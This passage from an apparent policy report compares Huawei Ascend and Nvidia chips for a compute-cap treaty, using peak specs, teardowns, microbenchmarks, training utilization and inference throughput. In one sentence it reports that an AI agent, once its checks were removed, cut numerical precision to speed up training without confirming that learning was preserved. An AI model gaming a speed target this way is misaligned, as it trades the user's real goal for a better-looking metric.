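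The total is probably rounded up. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Huawei engineers, reports prefill speed as both 5,655 tokens per second per chip and 3.76 tokens per second per TFLOP/s of peak performance. Dividing the first number by the second gives a peak of about 1,504 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If the chip runs 16-bit operations at half that rate, as is usual, its 16-bit peak is 752 TFLOP/s.

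CSET's formula gives the same number. Zuo and colleagues describe a chip with two dies and 24 active cores on each. If those cores do as much per cycle as the 910B's and run at the 910B2's clock of 1.8 GHz, the 48 cores have a peak of 752 TFLOP/s. A full machine would then reach 289,000 TFLOP/s, which a keynote speaker might well round to 300,000. At 752 TFLOP/s, a 910C equals 0.76 of an H100, the same rate that CNAS used implicitly.

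Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives a third figure for the 910C, up to 800 TFLOP/s. Under a cap of one million H100-equivalents, China could hold 1.24 million 910Cs if each is rated at 800 TFLOP/s, or 1.32 million if each is rated at 752. The difference of about 80,000 chips is worth negotiating over, though it is small compared with the effect of binning on the 950.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD shows how rounding can mislead. Huawei advertises up to one million TFLOP/s for 1,024 chips, which implies 977 per chip, but its figure for the 64-chip cabinet implies 919. A treaty should therefore use the smallest unit for which a manufacturer publishes a total.

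Dividing also requires agreement on what counts as a chip. Huawei's technical documentation page *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD* describes two "Ascend AI Processors" joined into one module, with eight modules in each compute node. Xu's total of 384 counts modules, so an inspector who counted processors would find 768 in the same machine. Assigning each processor the 781 TFLOP/s of a whole module would double the machine's rating.

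The same ambiguity may have misled CSET. It found that Huawei's documents first listed 50 cores for the best 910C and later listed 24, and inferred that Huawei had cut the chip back to the level of a 910B. The later description by Zuo and colleagues suggests that 24 was the number of cores on one die.

### Opening the chip

Teardowns show what is on the silicon, including parts that the manufacturer has switched off. They have already corrected the public picture of Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues report that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others contained dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, although SMIC could also make them. An inspector who estimated the number of Ascend chips from SMIC's capacity alone would have missed most of the chips.

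Die area alone gives only a loose limit on peak performance. CSET puts the compute die of the original 910 at 456 square millimetres and each of its cores at 5.7. Eighty cores would fit if the die held nothing else, but the best model used 32 because memory and connections take up much of the space.

Die area is also a poor guide to peak throughput from one generation to the next. Epoch AI, the research group that published Somala and Bye's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, estimates that the 910C has two compute dies of about 665 square millimetres each and that the 950 has two of about 400. Scaling the 910C's 752 TFLOP/s by area gives about 450 for the 950, but the white paper lists 547 for the 36-core version. The scaled figure is about 17% too low, partly because the two chips are made with different manufacturing processes.

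Counting the cores in an image of the die is much more informative. An image could show whether the 910B has 32 cores with up to 12 switched off, or whether Huawei designed a smaller die with fewer cores, which CSET could not tell from documents. Multiplying the number of cores on the die by their highest plausible clock speed gives an upper limit on the peak. An image can't show which cores work in a particular chip, and taking a chip apart usually destroys it, so inspectors could examine only samples.

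Images can also test claims about memory. Xu described the 950PR's memory as a low-cost form of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits right beside the compute dies. Epoch AI points to a purported image of the chip in which the memory modules are too far from the dies to be HBM. It thinks Huawei probably used something closer to the cheaper memory in phones and laptops. The type of memory doesn't affect the chip's peak, but it would matter for a treaty that also limited memory bandwidth.

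### Running microbenchmarks

Microbenchmarks, small programs that each measure one property of a chip, can show which cores are active without damaging the chip. In October 2026, Shan and Patel published tests of a 950PR with 28 matrix units and 128 GiB of memory. The white paper's 28-core 950PR has only 112 GB, so their chip matched none of the versions Lockwood lists. Shan and Patel had seen many variants of the 950 and thought some were probably simulated or meant only for testing. Even so, a treaty's list of approved versions would need a procedure for chips not on it.

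One test counted the vector units. Shan and Patel wrote a program in which each memory read depended on the result of the one before, so the chip could not work ahead. They ran more and more copies at once and timed the reads:

- up to 18 copies, a read took about 134 billionths of a second
- at 56 copies it took 182
- at 64 copies it took 391

A chip with 56 vector units would show this jump after 56 copies, because the extra copies would have to wait for a second turn. Each core in the 950 has two vector units and one matrix unit, so 56 vector units would mean 28 cores.

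Shan and Patel then ran a similar program on each unit separately and compared how long each took to reach the same places in memory. The units fell into two groups, which matched the two compute dies. To find out which units shared resources, they kept one unit busy while timing another. By running matrix and vector units together, they identified which pair of vector units belonged with each matrix unit.

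An inspector could use the core count to choose the right row of the white paper, which lists 804 TFLOP/s in 8-bit formats for 28 cores. The test does not depend on how well Huawei's software runs an AI model, so it avoids the main weakness of delivered throughput. But the owner could switch off cores before the inspector arrived, and the program would count only the rest. The result is therefore a lower limit on the number of cores, while a teardown gives an upper limit. If a sample die has 36 cores and the chips under test show 28, the parties can dispute at most eight cores per chip.

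### Ratings in H100-equivalents

Dividing a chip's TPP (peak times bit length) by the H100's 15,824 gives its rating in H100-equivalents.

| Chip and source of the peak | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Bits | TPP | H100-equivalents | Chips per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 910C, from the system total | 781.25 | 16 | 12,500 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| 910C, from cores and clock | 752 | 16 | 12,032 | 0.76 | 1.32 |
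| 950, from the keynote | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 0.51 | 1.98 |
| 950 with 28 cores | 804 | 8 | 6,432 | 0.41 | 2.46 |
| B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 3.41 | 0.29 |

The B300's peak figure comes from Epoch AI. By these ratings, one B300 equals 4.3 910Cs or 6.75 950s, but these ratios depend on the number format. Nvidia's earlier GB200 has a 16-bit peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, or 2.5 H100-equivalents. If the B300's 16-bit speed is similar, a treaty that rated all chips in 16-bit arithmetic would lower the B300's rating from 3.41 to about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The United States could then hold over a third more B300s under the same cap.

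The 950 has a much lower TPP than the older 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because they contain fewer defects, which matters more now that Huawei depends on SMIC. The 950 improved in ways that TPP does not measure, such as connections 2.5 times as fast and, in the 950DT, faster memory.

Huawei's forecasts suggest how much this matters. Xu expected the full Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips, to train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip machine and run them 26.5 times as fast. It has 21.3 times as many chips, so each 950DT would be about 20% slower than a 910C in training and 24% faster in inference. Its TPP is 36% lower. Under a cap based on TPP, China could therefore hold 1.56 times as many 950DTs as 910Cs, even though Huawei expected more inference from each 950DT.

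The ratings would also need frequent additions. According to Lockwood, Huawei announced in September 2026 that one version of the Ascend 960 would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Its planned system has 4,096 chips and a peak of 8 million TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. That is about 1,950 TFLOP/s per chip, which would make a 960 roughly equal to an H100.

### Why real matrix multiplication falls short of the datasheet

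Nvidia's figures need the same scrutiny. The H100's 8-bit peak is 1,979 TFLOP/s for dense computation and 3,958 with sparsity. If a treaty compared the sparse figure with Huawei's 1,000 TFLOP/s for the 950, one H100 would count as almost four 950s instead of two, and China could hold twice as many 950s.

The companies also count different circuits. Nvidia's 989 TFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic on the H100 covers only the tensor cores, while Huawei's figures for the 950 add the vector units to the matrix units. Lockwood notes that the matrix units run twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones. The 36-core version peaks at 547 TFLOP/s in 16-bit and 1,034 in 8-bit, so the matrix units must contribute the difference, 487 TFLOP/s, to the 16-bit peak, and the vector units the other 60. The chip has 0.55 of the H100's 16-bit peak by the stated figures, but 0.49 if only matrix units are counted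 for both. A 16-bit matrix multiplication uses only the matrix units, so it could reach at most 89% of Huawei's stated peak.

The H100's peak also assumes a clock speed of 1.83 billion cycles per second, but multiplying large matrices can use so much power that the chip slows its clock to stay within its power limit. If an H100 slowed to, say, 1.5 billion cycles per second, its 528 tensor cores could perform at most 811 trillion operations per second, or 82% of the datasheet peak, even if they never waited for data. Ascend chips have power limits too. A treaty could rate every chip at its maximum clock speed, which would be simple but would overrate whichever chip slowed more under load.

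Zuo and colleagues multiplied 8-bit integer matrices of several sizes on one die of the CloudMatrix chip and reached 77.4% to 82.7% of the die's peak. Memory bandwidth did not limit the program, which used at most 327 billion bytes per second, far less than the die can supply. Huawei states on its Atlas 650E page that performance in actual tests may deviate from the theoretical figure by less than 1%. If the vector units supply 11% of the peak, that can't be true of matrix multiplication in 16-bit formats.

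Zuo and colleagues compared Ascend directly with Nvidia on an attention operation from DeepSeek's models. When arithmetic speed was the limit, DeepSeek's version reached 66.7% of the peak on an H800, the variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and Huawei's reached 65.4% on an Ascend die. Multiplying the 910C's exchange rate by the ratio of these percentages raises it only from 1.27 to 1.29. The result suggests that a 910C can use about as much of its peak as an H800 when its software is good enough, although Huawei had an interest in the outcome and engineers on both sides had carefully tuned this one operation.

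## Reported training runs: how much of the peak each side achieves

Tests of single operations show what a chip can do under favourable conditions. Training a large model also involves moving data among thousands of chips, waiting for the slowest ones and restarting after faults. Developers on both sides have published the model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of whole training runs, but they count operations differently. Where the published numbers can be converted to a common count, Ascend chips have lower MFU than Nvidia chips, so a treaty based on delivered throughput would allow China more chips than one based on peak performance. The unadjusted figures suggest the opposite, because some of the highest come from Ascend chips.

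### Huawei's Pangu models

In *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a Huawei team describes training a dense model with 135 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend chips at an MFU of over 52%. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Each chip had 64 GB of memory, which is consistent with the 910B.

The team split each layer's matrices among eight chips, split the layers into a pipeline of eight stages, and ran 128 copies of this 64-chip arrangement on different data. A pipeline wastes time at the start and end of each training step, when some stages have nothing to do. With p stages and n small batches passing through them, the idle share is

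(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

With 8 stages and 16 batches, the idle share is about 30%. Giving each chip six small groups of layers instead of one large group has the same effect as multiplying the number of batches by six, and it cut the idle share to 6.8%. By also balancing the stages carefully, the team reached an MFU of about 43%. Several other changes together raised MFU to 52%, which means about a fifth more throughput from the same chips. These included merging operations, dividing long texts more evenly among chips, reusing data, and adding a kernel that exchanges results with other chips while a matrix multiplication is still running.

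Huawei's next large model, described in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), is sparse. It has 718 billion parameters but uses only 39 billion for each token, because a router picks eight of the 256 small networks, called experts, in each layer. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips, and a chip with popular experts holds up the others. On about 6,000 chips the team reached an MFU of 30.0% and 1.46 million tokens per second. It reports these cumulative gains in MFU over its starting point:

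- 15.8% from recomputing only selected intermediate results and moving others to the server's main memory
- 28.6% after also overlapping communication with computation
- 49.2% after also reducing delays in the ordinary processors that send work to the Ascend chips
- 58.7% after also merging more operations

Huawei also designed the model to suit the chip. The team simulated about 10,000 designs on the 910B, and the winner, with 61 layers, trained nearly 15% faster in simulation than an otherwise identical design with 66. The team also chose matrix dimensions that are multiples of 256, because the chip's matrix unit works on blocks of 16 by 16 numbers. The 30.0% therefore comes from a model designed to run well on Ascend, and a reference workload agreed between two governments would probably suit the chip less well.

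### Other developers on Ascend

China Telecom has trained larger models on Ascend with Huawei's help. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of sparse models with 105 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, the largest trained on 8,192 devices. The series' successor, Xing 4, includes a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, which China Telecom pretrained on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. Training of trillion-parameter versions is under way, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026).

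The Xing 4 team timed training steps on 1,024 chips, using 16 sequences of 262,144 tokens in each step. The fastest configuration took 24.5 seconds per step, or about 167 tokens per second per chip. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is 17 TFLOP/s per chip, less than 5% of the peak of a single 910C die. This figure understates the work done because it leaves out attention. In a profile of one layer's forward pass, attention and the selection of tokens to attend to took about 64% of the computing time.

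*HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei and Zhejiang University that trained a sparse model with 505 billion parameters on 384 cards at 421,000 tokens per second. The software counts each card as two devices, so the speed is 1,096 tokens per second per card, or 548 per device. Exchanging the divided-up parameters and gradients took only 2.9% of the time, which shows how well the newer machines handle communication.

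### Runs on Nvidia chips

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the most detailed recent account of a large training run on Nvidia hardware. The company Reflection pretrained Beam, a sparse model with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, on 6,144 GB300 chips. Steady-state MFU was 21%, or about 473 TFLOP/s per chip. In later training on long texts, MFU fell to a median of 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000.

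Older Nvidia chips have often reached higher percentages. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report (December 2024) put pretraining at 180,000 H800 hours per trillion tokens. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so each chip delivered about 343 TFLOP/s, or 35% of the 16-bit peak.

Results on the H100 vary widely even with the same family of software. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Nvidia's Megatron framework as the baseline for an AI agent that writes a training framework for each combination of model and chip. On H100s, Megatron reached 48.5% of peak with a dense model of 1 billion parameters and 48.7% with one of 8 billion, but only 23.5% with a sparse model. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on language models for Turkish law, reports a median of about 20% for a dense model of 1.7 billion parameters trained with Megatron-based software on H100s in a Spanish supercomputer.

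The table converts these figures into delivered throughput, using each developer's own MFU. For the 910B, it uses CSET's range of peaks, 280 to 400 TFLOP/s. He and colleagues also trained their 1-billion-parameter model on an Ascend 910. Their code is written for a chip with 20 matrix cores, which fits the 910B versions with peaks of 280 and 313 TFLOP/s.

| Run | Chip | Model | Reported MFU | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Delivered (TFLOP/s) |
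|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra* | Ascend 910B | dense, 135 billion | 52% | 280–400 | 146–208 |
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | Ascend 910B | sparse, 39 billion active | 30.0% | 280–400 | 84–120 |
| He and colleagues | Ascend 910 | dense, 1 billion | 40.2% | 280–313 | 113–126 |
| He and colleagues | H100 | dense, 1 billion | 48.5% | 989 | 480 |
| He and colleagues | H100 | sparse, 3 billion active | 23.5% | 989 | 232 |
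| *Mecellem Models* | H100 | dense, 1.7 billion | about 20% | 989 | about 200 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | GB300 | sparse, 23.4 billion active | 21% | 2,250 | 473 |

### Why weaker software can go with a higher MFU

Huawei's dense model has the highest MFU in the table, and its sparse model has a higher MFU than either sparse model on Nvidia chips. Yet each chip in the Beam run delivered about four to six times the throughput of each chip in the Pangu Ultra MoE run, even when Huawei's own MFU figure is used.

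One reason is that a chip with a very high peak is harder to keep busy. Suppose a training step takes 10 milliseconds of arithmetic at full speed and then 10 milliseconds of communication, so the MFU is 50%. If the chip is replaced with one that has three times the peak and the network stays the same, the arithmetic takes 3.3 milliseconds and the communication still takes 10. The MFU falls to 25%, although the new chip delivers 1.5 times the throughput.

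Beam's chips each had 400 Gbit/s of bandwidth between racks, or 5.6 TFLOP/s of peak compute per Gbit/s. Pangu Ultra's chips each had 200 Gbit/s between servers, or 1.4 to 2.0 TFLOP/s per Gbit/s. Nvidia's racks partly make up for their lower bandwidth relative to compute by joining up to 72 chips with much faster links, while Huawei's servers of that generation joined eight. The Pangu team describes Ascend, too, as having a lot of computing power relative to its communication and memory bandwidth, so the effect probably explains only part of the difference.

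The share of peak throughput a chip achieves depends at least as much on the model being trained as on the chip. *TurboGR* (2026) reports training recommendation models on the Ascend 910B1 with an MFU of 0.43% for a model with 170,000 parameters and 39.34% for one with 202 million, both on sequences of 2,048 items. The smaller model requires so little arithmetic that the chip spends most of its time on other work. A government that could choose the model could therefore get an understated rating without tampering with any software.

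### How counting rules change the figure

Dense models tend to have higher MFUs than sparse ones, as the H100 results show. Comparing Pangu Ultra's 52% with Beam's 21% therefore mostly compares two model designs. Even for the same model, several conventions affect the reported MFU.

One difference between the reports is how they count attention. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so about half of the full attention calculation is unnecessary. He and colleagues count only the necessary half, Ding and colleagues use a formula that counts all of it, and Reflection leaves attention out. He and colleagues' AI-written framework reached 46.4% of peak with the 1-billion-parameter model on Ascend, where attention made up 15.2% of the operations by their count. For the same run, the figure would be about 39% with attention left out and about 53% with the full calculation counted. Leaving out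 attention also lowers Beam's figures for long texts, because the chips do more uncounted work as the texts get longer.

Recomputation can make a larger difference. A system that recomputes the whole forward pass performs about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, so counting the extra work would raise a reported MFU by a third. The definition of MFU excludes this work, but an inspector who saw only a percentage could not tell whether a developer had excluded it.

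MFU also depends on which peak is used as the denominator. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic. Its MFU was 35% against the 16-bit peak but would be about 17% against the 8-bit peak. On Ascend, excluding the vector units from the peak, as Huawei did before the 910B, raises the MFU by about 6%.

Finally, developers differ over which time to count. The benchmark from Ding and colleagues uses the full duration of a step for GPUs. For Google's TPUs, it uses only the time the chips spent executing operations with recorded model FLOP, so idle time does not lower the score. The Turkish medians exclude time spent saving and validating the model. Reflection's 18% for Beam includes slow running after restarts but not periods when training had stopped completely.

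### Sparse models on a common count

*Pangu Ultra MoE* gives enough information to recalculate throughput by Reflection's rule, which is 6 FLOP per active parameter and nothing for attention:

1.46 million tokens per second × 6 × 39 billion ÷ 6,000 chips ≈ 57 TFLOP/s per chip

This is well below the 84 to 120 TFLOP/s that the reported MFU implies. By Reflection's rule, Pangu Ultra MoE had an MFU of 14% to 20%, compared with Beam's 21%. A misprint is unlikely, because the same discrepancy appears in Huawei's starting figures of 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips at an MFU of 18.9%. Huawei must have counted more operations per token or used a lower peak. Attention could account for some of the extra operations. If it took up a larger share of the work in Pangu Ultra MoE than the 2% it took up in Beam, Reflection's rule understates Pangu Ultra MoE's MFU by more than it does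 Beam's.

The exchange rate depends heavily on the choice of count. Dividing 473 by 57 gives 8.3 Ascend 910Bs per GB300. Multiplying the ratio of peaks by the ratio of the two published MFUs gives only 3.9 to 5.6. Under a cap of one million GB300s or their equivalent, China could hold 8.3 million 910Bs by the first calculation and at most 5.6 million by the second. A treaty based on published MFUs, without the token counts behind them, could get the number of chips wrong by millions.

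DeepSeek V3 is a closer match for Huawei's model, with 37 billion active parameters against 39 billion and the same number of layers and experts. Each H800 delivered 343 TFLOP/s, as much as six 910Bs, although its 16-bit peak is between 2.5 and 3.5 times that of one 910B. Software accounts for only part of this difference, because DeepSeek used 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 910B lacks. DeepSeek also used about a third as many chips, and smaller clusters are usually easier to keep busy.

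### One model on both chips

He and colleagues avoided most of these differences by training the same 1-billion-parameter model on both chips. They first used standard frameworks, Megatron on the H100 and Huawei's MindSpeed on Ascend, and then let the AI agent write a framework for each chip.

| | H100 MFU | Ascend 910 MFU | Ratio of MFUs | Ascend chips per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak only | | | 1.00 | 3.2 |
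| Standard frameworks | 48.5% | 40.2% | 1.21 | 3.8 |
| AI-written frameworks | 50.8% | 46.4% | 1.09 | 3.5 |

The last column assumes the Ascend version with a peak of 313 TFLOP/s. With standard software, the Ascend chip achieved a smaller share of its peak than the H100 did, as one would expect given its younger software stack. The AI-written frameworks closed more than half of that gap. With those frameworks, the throughput rule would give China only about 9% more chips than the peak rule.

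The test has two main weaknesses. He and colleagues could not confirm that MindSpeed's log counts operations the way they do, so the 40.2% is less certain than the other three figures. They also used only two chips of each type, and other problems arise in large clusters. When they trained the model on 32 Ascend chips, MindSpeed's MFU was 33.6%. The Xing 4 team found that keeping background programs off the processors that feed the Ascend chips raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 chips but by 5–10% on 8,192. A treaty that measured throughput would therefore have to fix the size of the cluster as well as the model.

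The comparisons suggest that Nvidia's advantage in utilization ranges from about 10–20% for a small dense model on two chips to roughly a factor of two for a large sparse one. The larger estimate comes from a single pair of runs that also differed in number format, cluster size and engineering team. It also reflects Huawei's early 2025 software, and the Pangu team was already working on further improvements.

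### Failed runs and lost time

An MFU table includes only runs that worked. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with encouragement from the Chinese authorities. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on them, even with Huawei engineers on site. It used Nvidia chips for training instead and kept Ascend for inference. The Ascend chips may have been busy for much of that time, but a failed run produces no useful training, whatever its MFU.

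Some training faults don't affect speed. Before one large run on thousands of devices, Liu and colleagues found that training diverged between two hardware platforms. The forward pass matched but the backward pass did not, and they traced the difference to how one framework applied weight decay, a routine adjustment that keeps parameters small. The faulty version would have scored normally on a speed test. A change meant to raise speed may also harm learning. When He and colleagues removed the checks on their AI agent, it lowered the numerical precision of part of the training to go faster, without establishing that the model would learn as well. A throughput test for a treaty would have to check the trained model, or at least its learning curve, as well as training speed.

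Nvidia clusters also lose a lot of time. Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days and recovered from 103 interruptions, about one every five hours of available training time. After an interruption, training took a median of 9.7 minutes to resume and another 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal speed. Steps that counted towards the final model took up 77.0% of the total time. Fixes introduced for the last fifth of the run raised this share to 92.3% for that part.

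Anyone can check such a run from its totals. Beam processed 23.8 trillion tokens, so at 6 × 23.4 billion FLOP per token its 6,144 chips delivered an average of 287 TFLOP/s over the 21.9 days, or 12.8% of peak, against the 21% reported for steady running. Excluding 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes gives 13.9%, close to the product of the 18% MFU and the 77.0% of time that counted. An average over the whole run is harder to inflate by choosing a good hour to measure. But it also includes time lost to broken cables and slow repairs, so the owner of a badly run data centre would be allowed more chips.

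Huawei and its customers had reasons to publish high figures for Ascend, and Reflection and DeepSeek had reasons to advertise efficient training. If they reported the figures honestly and the counting rule is known, a good result sets a minimum for what a chip can do on that kind of model. A chip with a low result may still be capable of much more, since results for dense models on the H100 ranged from 20% to 49%. Negotiators could therefore use the best published runs to reject a rating that was clearly too low, but not to find out how much better a chip might run with unpublished software.

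## Serving measurements: why the ratio for inference differs from the ratio for training

Training applies each parameter to thousands of tokens at a time, so arithmetic and communication between chips limit its speed. Serving a model to users depends much more on memory speed, where Ascend chips are closer to Nvidia's than they are in peak performance. An exchange rate measured in serving can therefore be much lower than one measured in training. It can even fall below the peak-based rate, in which case a treaty based on delivered throughput would allow China fewer chips than one based on peak performance.

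### The roofline model

Engineers estimate the top speed of a program with the roofline model, which compares two limits and takes the lower one:

achievable speed = the lesser of peak performance and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of arithmetic operations a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. If a model stores each parameter in one byte and uses each parameter for two operations per token, processing n tokens together gives 2n operations per byte.

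The fastest version of the Ascend 950DT has an 8-bit peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s and reads 4 trillion bytes per second. It therefore reaches its arithmetic limit at 250 operations per byte, which takes 125 tokens at two operations per byte for each token. Nvidia's B300 is the GPU in the GB300, which pairs it with an Nvidia processor. Its 8-bit peak is about 4,500 TFLOP/s, twice the 16-bit peak given above for the GB300. It reads 8 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 281 tokens to reach its limit.

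| Tokens processed together | Operations per byte | 950DT (TFLOP/s) | B300 (TFLOP/s) | 950DTs per B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 100 | 400 | 800 | 2.0 |
| 125 | 250 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 3.2 |
| 300 | 600 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 4.5 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 4.5 |

The last row of the table corresponds to prefill of a 4,096-token prompt, and decode for a few dozen users falls in the upper rows. Under a cap of one million B300s or their equivalent, China could hold 4.5 million 950DTs if the treaty rated chips on prefill and 2 million if it rated them on decode. If both chips used 4-bit arithmetic, the prefill rate would rise from 4.5 Huawei chips per B300 to 6.75.

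Real decode depends on memory even more than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, each expert in a sparse model processes only some of the tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so the system must process about 4,000 tokens together to give the average expert 125. Second, the model stores intermediate results for a conversation's earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. Each conversation has its own cache, so users can't share a read of it as they can with the parameters.

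TPP does not measure memory bandwidth. It gives the 950DT and the 950PR the same rating because they have the same compute die, although matching a B300's memory bandwidth would take five 950PRs but only two 950DTs. By TPP, one B300 equals 6.75 of either. If the United States held a million B300s and China held 6.75 million 950DTs, the Chinese chips would have 3.4 times the total memory bandwidth. A peak-based rule that left China behind in training could therefore put it well ahead in decode, provided that its software used the bandwidth about as well as Nvidia's.

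That proviso matters because the roofline gives only an upper limit, which leaves out communication between chips and any weakness in the software. In July 2026, 快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026) said in its headline that the 950DT had outperformed the B300 on the Chinese model Kimi K3, but nobody had run the model on the chip. According to the article, an internet user abroad had calculated the result from specifications, and the advantage was in tokens per watt.

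### DeepSeek's 60%

The best-known figure for Ascend inference is that a 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* attributes it to DeepSeek researchers and adds that hand-tuned kernels could improve on it. The article does not give the model, number format, batch size (how many requests the chip handled together) or latency limit. XPU.pub's *Huawei's Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China's AI Void* traces the figure to DeepSeek reports that had since been deleted, and says details are unavailable. The think tank IFP nevertheless repeated it in an argument for tighter export controls.

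XPU.pub thought 60% was in line with the ratio of the two chips' 16-bit peaks. With the 910C's peak at 752 TFLOP/s, as inferred above, that ratio is 76%. If the 60% figure is correct, the share of its peak that the 910C delivered was about a fifth smaller than the H100's. But the test may have measured decode, for which peak performance is the wrong thing to compare.

If a treaty used the 60% figure as its exchange rate, one H100 would count as 1.67 910Cs, compared with 1.32 by peak specifications. Under a cap of one million H100s, the difference is about 350,000 910Cs. The treaty shouldn't rely on the 60% figure for this, because nobody can trace it to a described test.

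### Huawei's measurements on DeepSeek-R1

Zuo and colleagues served DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix machine, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. The decode chips worked as a single group with one expert on each die, which let each expert collect tokens from all the users at once. The model ran in 8-bit integers. Its scores on 16 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics were close to those of DeepSeek's own service, so the speed did not noticeably reduce quality.

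With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, each 910C processed 5,655 tokens per second in prefill. In decode it produced 1,943 tokens per second while keeping the time between a user's tokens below 50 milliseconds. Zuo and colleagues compared this with published results for the H100 and the H800, which have the same peak as each other. The H100 results came from the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving engine.

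| Nvidia result | Prefill (tokens/s per chip) | Decode (tokens/s per chip) | 910Cs per Nvidia chip, prefill | 910Cs per Nvidia chip, decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's live service, H800 | 4,026 | 1,850 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek's test profile, H800 | 7,839 | 2,325 | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| SGLang, H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

Five of these six rates are below 1.32, the rate based on peak performance. In the comparison with SGLang, a throughput rule would allow China about 1.1 million 910Cs for every million H100s, about 200,000 fewer than the peak rule would. The throughput rule favoured China in the training comparisons above because the Ascend chips used less of their peak than Nvidia's did.

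The 1.39 rate probably overstates Nvidia's advantage. Zuo and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's test profile reflects nearly perfect balance among the model's experts. They estimate that a 910C with perfect balance would reach 6,688 tokens per second, which would lower the rate to 1.17. The paper's abstract gives 6,688 as the prefill throughput, but that figure is a projection.

In live use, DeepSeek's H800s handled 9,213 prompt tokens per second per chip, but the service reused stored results for 56.3% of those tokens. The table's figure of 4,026 excludes them. An inspector who counted every token would more than double the chip's rating without any change in the hardware.

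Huawei's paper also led to some misleading headlines. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* reported a claim that the CloudMatrix system outperforms Nvidia processors. For the H100, the claim is based on tokens per second per TFLOP/s of peak performance. The 910C scored 3.76 in prefill and 1.29 in decode, compared with 3.18 and 1.10 for the H100. Like MFU, this measure favours chips with a low peak. Each H100 produced 11–12% more tokens per second than a 910C. The same article reports that, according to a Huawei scientist, the paper was meant to build confidence in Chinese chips.

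### Latency limits and text length

An operator can raise throughput by serving more users at once, but each user then waits longer for the next token. Zuo and colleagues measured decode on the 910C under several latency limits:

| Limit (milliseconds per token) | Prompt length | Output length | Requests per chip | Tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 128 | 2,733 |
| 50 | 2,048 | 256 | 112 | 2,360 |
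| 50 | 4,096 | 256 | 96 | 1,943 |
| 30 | 4,096 | 256 | 24 | 974 |
| 15 | 4,096 | 256 | 8 | 538 |

The fastest setting gives five times the throughput of the slowest on the same chip and model. Zuo and colleagues don't give Nvidia results for the two stricter limits. A negotiator who compared the 910C's 538 tokens per second with the H100's 2,172, which SGLang measured at about 56 milliseconds per token, would get a ratio of 4.0 instead of 1.1.

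The latency limit can change the exchange rate even when it is the same for both chips. Suppose each chip holds 20 billion bytes of model parameters and has to read all of them for every token. At 100 tokens per second per user, each chip has 10 milliseconds per token. In that time a 950DT can read 40 billion bytes and a B300 can read 80 billion. After reading the parameters, the 950DT can read 20 billion bytes of users' caches and the B300 can read 60 billion, so the B300 serves three times as many users. If the limit is relaxed to 50 tokens per second, the chips can read 60 billion and 140 billion bytes of caches, and the exchange rate falls to 2.3.

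The decode results also depend on an assumption about multi-token prediction, in which the model guesses an extra token at each step and then checks it. Huawei and SGLang both used this method and assumed that 70% of the guesses would be right, so each step produced 1.7 tokens on average. If only half were right, each step would produce 1.5 tokens and throughput would fall by 12%. Huawei has since avoided this assumption by publishing the time per decode step and letting customers calculate throughput from the number of tokens they get per step, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). A treaty could adopt the same practice.

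### MiniMax M4 and the choice of model

In December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax released M4, a sparse model with 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. Radar Digital's *MiniMax M4* (2026) reports that in MiniMax's tests each 950DT produced 1,589 tokens per second in total while every user received 100 per second, which is about 16 users per chip. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, each chip performed 210 trillion model FLOP per second. That is about a fifth of its 8-bit peak, which is high for decode.

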